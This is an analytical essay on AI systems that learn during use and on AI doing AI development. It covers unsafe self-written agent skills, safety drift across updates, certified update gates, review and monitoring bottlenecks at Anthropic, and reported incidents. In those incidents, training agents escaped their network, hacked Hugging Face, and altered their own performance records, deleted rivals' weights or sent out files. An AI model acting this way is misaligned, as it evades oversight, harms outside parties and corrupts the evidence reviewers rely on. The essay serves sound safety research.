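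To measure this, Mao and colleagues built SkillMisevo-Bench, a set of 525 tasks in 25 sequences. The first eighteen tasks in each sequence alternate between three malicious tasks and three related harmless ones, and the skill library is updated after every three. The last three tasks are harmless and run in a new session. The software deletes everything except the skill library between tasks, so a later change in behaviour must come from the skills. They tested four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, all running the same language model, with several methods of writing skills, for a total of 21 combinations.

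The agent wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, and in 15 the harm carried into the new session. Learning made the agent better at harmless tasks in 15 combinations but increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. A release gate that measured only usefulness would have let many of these changes through.

Half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, so the results do not show how often ordinary use would produce such skills. Every combination used the same underlying model, so it is also unclear whether other models are equally vulnerable. Language models did most of the scoring. On a sample of 450 recorded tasks, however, an independent model agreed with the majority of three human judges 93.56% of the time, about as often as the judges agreed with each other.

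Mao and colleagues also tested a safeguard, SafeEvolve, on one of the four agents. When the agent writes a skill, a critic marks any unsafe parts, and another component can delete or narrow them but cannot add text. When the agent later searches for a skill, the system ranks the candidates by usefulness minus risk. It also retires skills after repeated harm. In the new session, the share of tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill fell from 35.3% to 8.7%, and the share that ended in harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. That is a large improvement, but an agent that causes harm in one of every 25 harmless requests would still be unacceptable in most jobs.

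Skills are much easier to inspect than weights because a person can read the line that sends the file, but that person may not object to it. Mao and colleagues scored unsafe skills for stealthiness, meaning how legitimate the harmful step would look to a reviewer. A line that copies settings to a "team endpoint", for example, might look routine. *Skill-V* (2026), another preprint, proposes treating each skill as a versioned contract that new experience can prove wrong. The system tests stored skills against what happens later and revises those that fail, instead of only adding new ones.

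Learning in memory or skills is also easier to undo, but deleting the original entry may not be enough.

| What changed | What people can inspect | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The full text | Restore the earlier text | Notes the agent saved in the meantime |
| Memory | Each entry, and its source if the system records it | Correct or delete the entry | Summaries and skills based on it |
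| Skills | The procedure and any tests attached to it | Edit it, retire it or restore an earlier version | Copies, and other skills built on it |
| Weights in a separate adapter, such as LoRA | The training data and the model's behaviour | Remove the adapter | Memory and skills written while it was active |
| The model's main weights | The training data and the model's behaviour | Restore a saved copy | The same, while all later learning is lost |

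Chen and colleagues argue that showing a repair worked takes more evidence than showing an attack works. A single harmful result demonstrates an attack, but to confirm a repair the developer has to find everything derived from the bad entry and check that none of it can take effect later. In their survey of 683 papers, they found little evidence on repairing this derived material or on what happens when the agent resumes learning afterwards.

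### How small changes add up

Suppose that a model refuses 99% of the harmful requests in a test, and that each update multiplies this rate by 0.999. After n updates the rate is

refusal rate = 0.99 × 0.999ⁿ

| Updates | Time at five hours each | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 99% |
| 20 | About four days | 97% |
| 693 | Just under five months | 49.5% |
| 1,752 | One year | About 17% |

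The first update lowers the refusal rate by about 0.1 percentage points. If the developer tests each version on 1,000 prompts, the new version answers about one more prompt that it should have refused. The standard error, the typical size of the random error in such a test, is about 0.3 points, three times the change. To detect a change this small reliably, the developer would need about 85,000 prompts for each version. So the model could pass every comparison with its predecessor and still lose most of its safety training within a year.

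The example assumes that every update moves the refusal rate in the same direction. If each update were as likely to raise the rate as to lower it, and there were no ceiling at 100%, the typical net change over a year would be only about four points. But a model that learns from user satisfaction, as CodeBot does, would tend to refuse less with each update.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual preprint on running language models safely, suggest a measure of drift between successive versions:

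D(t, t+1) = share of requests that versions t and t+1 handle differently

Two versions treat a request differently if, for example, one answers it and the other refuses or passes it to a person. One suggestion is to test every update on a permanent set of prompts and examine the requests where the outcome changed. This would catch a sudden change, but in the example the measure never rises above about 0.1%.

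Comparing each version with the approved original solves this problem, as it did for the medical device that lost one percentage point per update. After 20 updates the refusal rate is two points below the original, about three times the random error in a comparison of two 1,000-prompt tests, so the developer would notice within a week. A system that learns in use therefore needs a fixed reference version, even though the version in use keeps changing. Someone also has to decide which behaviours may depart from the original, since the purpose of learning is to change some of them.

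### Logs, saved versions and limits on learning

If people can't approve each update, they can at least keep the ability to investigate and reverse it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes detailed logs of what a model learned in use. These logs help people trace a fault to a corrupted file or a group of malicious users. But they record what the model learned from, and reading that may not reveal how it changed the model, as with the number sequences that taught a model to prefer wolves.

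Saved copies of the weights help more. If a fault appeared at one update and stayed, engineers could test the middle version of a year's 1,752, then the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on, finding the update that caused it in 11 tests. A full copy of 7.6 billion weights at two bytes each takes about 15 gigabytes, so saving one every five hours for a year takes about 27 terabytes, which is affordable for a single model. For 3,067 cars that each learned separately, the copies would take about 80,000 terabytes. But the search doesn't work for gradual drift, where no single update causes the fault and the most recent acceptable version depends on how much drift the developer will accept.

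Developers can set a limit in advance on how far a system may drift in total. The system can learn freely until some measure of its distance from the approved version reaches the limit, then learning stops until someone has evaluated it again. The limit is useful only if the measure detects the changes that matter. A model can behave exactly as before on every test prompt and differently elsewhere, especially if it has learned to recognise the tests.

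Another proposal is to divide the system into a stable part, which holds the safety behaviour, and a part that learns. Freezing some of the weights is not enough. LoRA, for example, keeps the original weights frozen but adds a learned correction that can cancel their effect. The stable part must be able to override the part that learns. A separate checker that never learns can do this by blocking any action it recognises as dangerous.

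Abbas and colleagues propose avoiding most changes to the weights by storing new information in memory, where people can correct or delete it. The developer monitors how the system uses this information and moves only what proves stable into the weights, in infrequent updates with regression tests. The proposal also includes rules on what the system may write to memory, how long entries last and who can retrieve them. It keeps most of the benefit of learning in use while still requiring changes to the weights to pass a check before release, and it seems the most practical of these proposals. But Abbas and colleagues did not test it, and the SkillMisevo-Bench results show that memory needs its own safeguards.

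The Oxford essay also describes a possible check on the model's internals. If researchers had identified, for example, 50 internal features that produce refusals, software could test whether those features still worked after every batch of updates, and perhaps catch a fault before the model's behaviour changed. Existing methods describe fixed models, and the essay acknowledges that nobody has mature tools for tracking such features as a model learns.

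### Certified regions of weights

Mathematics offers a firmer kind of limit. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region around the approved weights in which every possible version meets a stated requirement. If T is the region and φ measures error on a task, the condition is

for every θ′ in T, average φ(θ′) ≤ δ

where δ is the highest acceptable error. The model may then learn from any data by any method, as long as software moves each update that leaves the region back to its edge.

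The simplest region gives every weight a lower and an upper limit. A program calculates the worst output that any combination of permitted weights could produce. Take an invented network with two weights that brakes when its score is above 1.5:

score = w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 2

If w₁ can range from 0.9 to 1.1 and w₂ from 0.4 to 0.6, the score for this scene stays between 1.7 and 2.3, so the car always brakes. If an update would set w₂ to 0.2, the software sets it to 0.4 instead. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues make the region as large as they can while the requirement still holds across a set of examples.

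The calculation already assumes the worst combination of changes, which answers the earlier objection that small changes across many weights can add up even when each weight is capped. Keeping the region centred on approved weights also prevents cumulative drift, so the guarantee is the same after 1,752 updates as after one.

The guarantee covers only the stated requirement, and only on data like the examples used to check it. A limited number of examples also demands a safety margin. For a measure such as accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1, the margin at 95% confidence is

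√(ln 20 / 2N)

where N is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples it is 3.9 percentage points, so to certify 90% accuracy the worst version in the region must score at least 93.9% on them.

Network size is a greater obstacle. The calculated worst case becomes more pessimistic as a network gets deeper and wider, until the permitted range for the early layers is so small that they can hardly learn. In their tests with large language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the model and training a single layer on top of it to recognise hate speech or judge the sentiment of a text. They certified only that layer and obtained useful guarantees, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy on the new task. Certifying a region for all the weights of a driving model is still a long way off.

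### What a gate can guarantee over many updates

Without such a region, a system that keeps changing itself needs some test to accept or reject each change. Scrivens (2026) claims in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* that no classifier can do this safely forever. A classifier here is any rule that uses measured features to sort updates into safe and unsafe. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its main theorem comes from a companion preprint, also by Scrivens.

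The theorem concerns two rates. At update n, the gate accepts a share δₙ of unsafe changes and a share TPRₙ of safe ones. Scrivens wants the δₙ to add up to a finite total over endless updates, so that the system has some chance of never accepting an unsafe change, while the TPRₙ add up without limit, so that it keeps improving. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features that the gate measures, then

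TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β, with β below 1

and a gate that becomes strict fast enough to meet the safety condition also stops accepting improvements. For example, if δₙ = 1/n³, C = 1 and β = 0.5, the gate would accept on average fewer than three safe changes in its entire existence.

The proof has several conditions. It requires an overlap between safe and unsafe changes and a risk that falls in a particular way over an unlimited future. Scrivens lists cases outside its scope, including short deployments with a generous allowance for risk, systems with large safety margins, and systems restricted to kinds of change for which safe and unsafe do not overlap. For a finite number of updates, the paper gives an exact ceiling for bell-shaped test scores:

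safe changes accepted ≤ N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

N is the number of updates, B is the largest total of the δₙ that the developer will tolerate, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Δ is the gap between the average scores of safe and unsafe updates, in standard deviations. With N = 500 and B = 1, the ceiling is 4 when Δ is 0.5, 95 when Δ is 2, and about 434 when Δ is 4. The result is more a reason to invest in tests that clearly separate safe updates from unsafe ones than a proof of impossibility.

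The gates in the experiments had little chance of separating safe changes from unsafe ones. In the main experiment, a network with 240 weights steered a simulated robot around three obstacles. Most of the 18 classifiers assessed a change from the weights or statistics about them, without running the robot. One classifier accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. Another rejected everything after the 42nd update. Two established methods accepted no unsafe changes when they had full access to the simulator, because in effect they ran the safety test itself. A release gate that drives each candidate through thousands of scenarios is more like those two methods than the classifiers that failed.

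Scrivens also recommends a certified region, a ball around a safe version of the weights. If the robot keeps a margin m from danger, and moving the weights by a distance d changes its path by at most L × d, then any change to the weights smaller than m/L is safe. To allow more learning, the system can move to the edge of the ball, test the version there and draw a new ball around it.

An experiment on the language model Qwen2.5-7B shows the weakness of that last step. With a safety test of ten prompts, the system advanced through 42 checkpoints without a failure and ended 234 ball radii from where it began. In a second run with 50 prompts, the test rejected 20 of 49 checkpoints, and the final model failed it. Scrivens could only estimate L for a model of this size, so the balls carried no firm guarantee, and the only evidence that each new centre was safe came from a short list of prompts.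 Moving the centre also removes the limit on total drift from the approved version.

In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, also a preprint, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider systems that can redesign themselves as well as adjust their weights. They prove that such a system can still learn reliably from a limited number of examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if there is a ceiling on the capacity of every design it could reach. They measure capacity by the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. Without a ceiling, a system that keeps enlarging itself to fit its latest data can reach a point where it could fit any data, and a good fit is then no evidence that it will do well on new cases.

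One proposed gate allows a change only if the change reduces the error on separate test data by a clear margin and the new design stays below a capacity ceiling fixed before anyone looks at those data. In simulations, systems with this gate made a few early changes and then stopped, while systems without it kept growing and became worse on new cases.

A model that only adjusts its weights has a fixed capacity, so it is already on the safe side of this boundary, but that offers little assurance in practice. The standard upper bound on capacity for a common type of network grows slightly faster than its number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights the theory would require more test examples than anyone has. The proof also analyses one kind of self-modification at a time and assumes that the examples are drawn independently from a source that never changes. That assumption fails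 when drivers adapt to a fleet's behaviour or when a model writes its own training data.

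## When AI does the developers' part of the work

Suppose a company wants its driverless cars to brake less often for harmless things, such as a drifting plastic bag. An AI agent proposes the project, picks the recordings, writes the reward and the training code, runs the training and drafts the test report. An engineer approves each step and a safety board approves the release. Each version is fixed, but the approvals are a check only if the engineer and the board understood what they were approving.

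In this example the agent changes somebody else's model. A language model developer can also use its current model to build the next one. The model then takes part in changing its own weights, which is a kind of self-modification even if people approve every stage.

### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, has published the most detailed figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that the company merged to production, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its method of attributing lines to Claude has gaps and people did not write all of the remaining lines by hand. The company's leaders had publicly given estimates of 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code.

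The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing says Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. That is ten points higher than the May figure, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution or state how much of the code reaches production without human editing. The prospectus also warns that no third party has verified several of the company's operating metrics.

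A count of lines of code doesn't show who made the decisions, so Anthropic built an index with six levels of automation, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At the top level, an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all with no person involved. Anthropic says none of the work it measured had reached that level.

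Claude did much of the measuring. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude researched how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The index describes how people and Claude divide the work, not how well people supervise it, so a task counts as led by Claude whether the supervisor read every line or none.

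Outsiders have had little evidence to check such claims against. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, said in January 2026 that evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal work, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings. Since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. METR found that people still controlled the research but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

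Most of the evidence behind these conclusions is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speedup could help others go faster, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR's account is still better evidence than Anthropic's own, since METR saw the data and was free to disagree.

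In its amended prospectus, quoted in Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic says it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive models entirely by itself, without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible.

### What an approver has to understand

Understanding means something different at each stage of the braking project.

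An objective like "fewer unnecessary stops" is easy to approve, but the engineer has to know what the company would give up to achieve it and how to tell an unnecessary stop from a necessary one that ended well. If a car stops for a child who then steps back onto the kerb, the stop looks unnecessary in the recording.

So far people have mostly kept this decision. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that each team closed:

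share closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, which the 97% figure doesn't show and anyone asked to approve the method for real use would need to know.

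**Data.** The agent delivers 50,000 clips of needless braking, some recorded and some generated. A sample will probably look fine, but the approver also needs to know what the agent left out and which models labelled or generated the rest. If the agent discarded every clip that the labelling network labelled with low confidence, it may have discarded most of the clips showing pedestrians in costume. The approver might discover this by sampling the discarded clips, but can't discover it by sampling only the delivered ones.

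**Reward.** Suppose that training charges the car c for braking when nobody is there, and K for failing to brake when somebody is. If p is the chance that a shape ahead is a person, braking is the better choice when

pK > c(1 − p), which means p > c / (c + K)

With K = 1,000 and c = 1, the car learns to brake whenever the chance that a shape is a person is above about 0.1%. The agent proposes raising c to 10, which is still small beside 1,000 but raises the threshold to about 1%. The car would then drive on towards a shape that has a 0.5% chance of being a person. An engineer who sees only that c went from 1 to 10 can't decide whether that is acceptable without working out the threshold. The reward rule that taught Cursor's Composer to send broken tool calls looked just as harmless as this change.

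Faults in training code can be harder to notice than faults in ordinary software, which often crash the program or give a visibly wrong answer. The training run may finish and produce a network that is only slightly worse in some situations. For example, a line that ignores labelled objects smaller than 200 pixels might speed up training and look like routine cleaning, but also remove distant pedestrians from the training data. The reviewer has to work out how such a line changes the training data, as well as confirm that the code runs.

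An agent that wrote both the training code and the tests may have made the same mistake in each, just as models built on the same base model can share mistakes. The approver should know which result would have led to rejection and whether the test could have produced it. To check this, engineers can take an old version of the model, deliberately damage its pedestrian detection, and run the test on it. If the damaged version passes, a pass by the new candidate is no evidence that it detects pedestrians.

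The board that decides on release can't redo the earlier work, so it needs to know which claims a person or a separate program confirmed and which come only from the agent's summary. Waymo's engineers attributed one candidate's extra simulated collisions to earlier, harder braking. An agent could write an equally plausible explanation that was false, so the board would want to see the braking records.

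All this takes time and skill, and both are scarcer when the agent can deliver a new proposal every hour.

### More changes for the same reviewers

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) reports on 802 developers whose pull requests rose to 2.09 times the baseline. The share that reviewers merged stayed flat, as did the share that developers later undid.

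If a project started with 100 pull requests, 80 merged and 2 reverted (invented figures), then 2.09 times the volume at the same rates would mean 209 pull requests, about 167 merged and about 4 reverted. Reviewers approved roughly twice as many changes, and roughly twice as many were later reverted. The unchanged rates are good evidence against the fear that a surge of bad code would immediately overwhelm the project.

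Flat merge and revert rates are much weaker evidence about the quality of review. Careful reviewers would produce a flat merge rate if the code were as good as before, but so would tired reviewers who approved most changes out of habit. The revert rate misses faults that nobody noticed and faults that developers repaired with a further change instead of undoing the original. Better code could also have made up for more superficial reading, in which case the rates would hold steady until the code got worse in a way the reviewers no longer read closely enough to catch.

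A company could tell these explanations apart by planting known faults in a few pull requests and counting how many the reviewers find, before and after the volume rises. With 50 planted faults, a detection rate of 60% would be uncertain by about 14 points either way, so the test could reveal a large drop but not a slight one.

At Anthropic the increase is far larger than 2.09. In the three months to September 2026, the average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times that of 2024. When the multiple for a typical engineer was 8, Anthropic warned that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. But a reviewer has to read the extra lines whether or not they are productive. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent 20 minutes a day reviewing 100 lines, at 300 lines an hour. At 45 times the volume, reviewing at the same speed would take 15 hours a day.

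Anthropic acknowledges that human code review has become a bottleneck, and cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up one part of a job. If review takes a share r of the original time and everything else becomes s times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

If human review takes r = 20% of the original time and AI does the rest s = 45 times faster, the whole job becomes about 4.6 times faster. Even if the rest took no time, the speedup would be only 5. A company can exceed that limit only by spending less human time reviewing each change, so it gains more from cutting review as the agents improve.

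An internal study that Anthropic published in October 2026 shows how much of this work AI has taken on. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week, according to a Russian summary, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. People are therefore spending more effort on supervision, but these figures don't show whether they understand a larger or smaller part of what the agents do.

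Automated systems do most of the monitoring. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor screens each action before it takes effect, and that month it blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly one in 47,000. A second system examines finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

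If, hypothetically, 100 of the flagged transcripts contained something serious, people would see at most 50 of them by this route, even if the software ranked them perfectly. Nobody could read 100,000 transcripts a week, so some filter like this is necessary. But people can learn little from those 50 cases about what the filter misses. To find out, they would also need to read a random sample of the transcripts it ranked low or never flagged.

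### Whether AI help makes for better approval

AI assistance could let people check more than they could alone. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change at Anthropic before it can merge. When the company tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service. Skilled engineers had written those bugs, and nobody had caught them in time. In the braking project, the approver could ask a second agent for the ten recordings in which the new reward changes the car's behaviour most, then watch them. That would take a few minutes and might reveal more than a day spent reading the training code.

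The same result means that two-thirds of the bugs went undetected. The test also used past faults serious enough to cause incidents, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate and no separate figure for code that Claude wrote. With that code, the author and the reviewer may overlook the same things. A human reviewer who sees that the code passed the automatic check may also read it less carefully, which could make the combined check worse than the careful human reading it replaced.

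Another Anthropic experiment suggests why deferring to the model is risky. The company collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and asked Claude models to propose the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's proposal better than the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals were better only about 20% of the time. If a researcher chooses well three times out of four, always taking the model's advice would improve about 31% of decisions (0.25 × 64% + 0.75 × 20%) and leave the rest no better or make them worse. The advice is most useful when the researcher is wrong, but researchers would need it less if they could tell when that was.

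Assistance helps an approver most when it produces something they can easily check, such as a recording to watch, a failing test to rerun or a threshold to recalculate. If a summary only concludes "no significant safety impact", the approver has to trust it or repeat the work. A company could require agents to submit checkable evidence with every proposal, which would slow the agents down but take much less effort than reading everything.

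### Training that reaches outside

A release gate protects the public from a candidate only if the candidate can do no harm before it reaches the gate. That condition nearly holds for a driving network that trains in simulation, because its outputs steer a simulated car. But when a language model learns to write programs and use tools, the training software runs those programs, often on machines connected to other machines, so this kind of offline training is not cut off from the rest of the world.

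OpenAI disclosed that on 20 September 2026 an agent in one of its training runs reached outside the network it was permitted to use. The company stopped the run and paused training of its most capable models, saying it would resume only with further safeguards. It had previously paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of hacking ability. The September case poses a bigger problem for the pipeline, because a model still in training acted on the outside world before anyone had a candidate model to approve or reject.

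A model may also damage the training process from within. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Half*, trained eight small language models by reinforcement learning on ordinary programming problems. The training software ran each program a model wrote and rewarded the model for passing test cases. The researchers added a background story to the model's instructions. In one example, a file recorded the model's training performance, and poor performance might lead the developers to abandon it. They then looked for programs that did something harmful while solving the problem, such as changing the recorded accuracy from 75% to 99%, deleting a rival model's weights or sending a secret file to an outside server.

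The reward came from the test cases and altering the file earned nothing, so this isn't reward hacking. When given only background information, with no hint of what to do, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did something harmful in 74.4% of cases. The other seven models did so in 3.3% to 29.2% of cases. These figures are averages, and rates differed widely between kinds of harm. Qwen3-8B altered recorded results in every test of that kind, but it never did six of the nine other kinds of harm.

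The 74.4% is the share of cases in which at least one harmful program appeared at any point in training. If a run produced 10,000 programs and each had a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, about 63% of runs would contain at least one. A model that writes harmless programs nearly all the time could therefore still get this score. A single harmful program could delete a file that nobody has copied, and if such programs are that rare, inspecting a few hundred outputs would probably miss them.

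Zhang and colleagues also wrote the stories to give the models a motive, and a real developer has no reason to tell a model which folder holds its rival's weights. But in further tests they put the background information in files on the training machine instead of in the instructions, and models still found it and acted on it. Real training machines contain many such files. The models were small, with at most 14 billion weights, and the experiments do not show whether larger ones with more safety training would do the same.

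### A safety case before the run continues

Waymo writes its safety case before it releases a version, whereas OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes requiring one before a training run continues. The people with a veto would then decide whether the next stretch of training is safe while the model is still changing.

Moving the approval step earlier makes sense because a later veto can't reverse some of the harm done during training. Engineers can discard the weights or go back to an earlier copy, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but they can't recall a message an agent has sent or undo an intrusion into another company's computers.

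An argument for continuing a training run would have to differ from one for releasing a model, because there is no fixed version to test. A good record so far proves little. If agents have completed 10 million training exercises without leaving their permitted network, the true escape rate could still be three in 10 million by the 3/n rule, so the next 10 million exercises might include about three escapes. That bound also assumes that the model does not change, but the purpose of the run is to make it more capable.

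The more dependable part of the case would concern what the model can reach during training. If the training machines have no internet connection, the model can't reach the internet over the network, however training changes its weights. If they have a filtered connection, the argument depends on the filter withstanding a model that is getting better at finding ways around obstacles, and engineers would need to test the filter by attacking it with the strongest model available. Having no connection is safer but rules out some kinds of training, such as learning to do research on the live web. A developer that wants those would have to explain what each agent can reach, how quickly a monitor would notice a breach and who can stop the run at any hour.

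The case would also need to expire at a set point. A developer could approve training up to a certain amount of computing or a certain score on a test of hacking ability, then stop and examine the latest checkpoint before continuing. This resembles the mileage caps on a new version of driving software, but here each stage produces a more capable system than the one people last examined. Shorter stages reduce that gap in capability but leave less time for each review, and leaving a large cluster of processors idle during a two-day review is expensive.

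Judging capability is hard even without that pressure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic admits in its amended prospectus that data on the pace of progress arrives late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. A capability limit does not work as a safeguard if the developer discovers months later that the model has passed it.

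Much of the evidence would come from AI systems as well. Claude already helps automate Anthropic's evaluations and safety audits. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, models altered files that included records of their own performance, which a reviewer would consult before letting a run continue. The developer can guard against this by storing logs and test results on machines that the training job can only read from or can't reach at all, and by having a separate program recompute a sample of the scores from saved weights. An approver can verify these safeguards without understanding the model, and should probably do so before reading the rest of the case.
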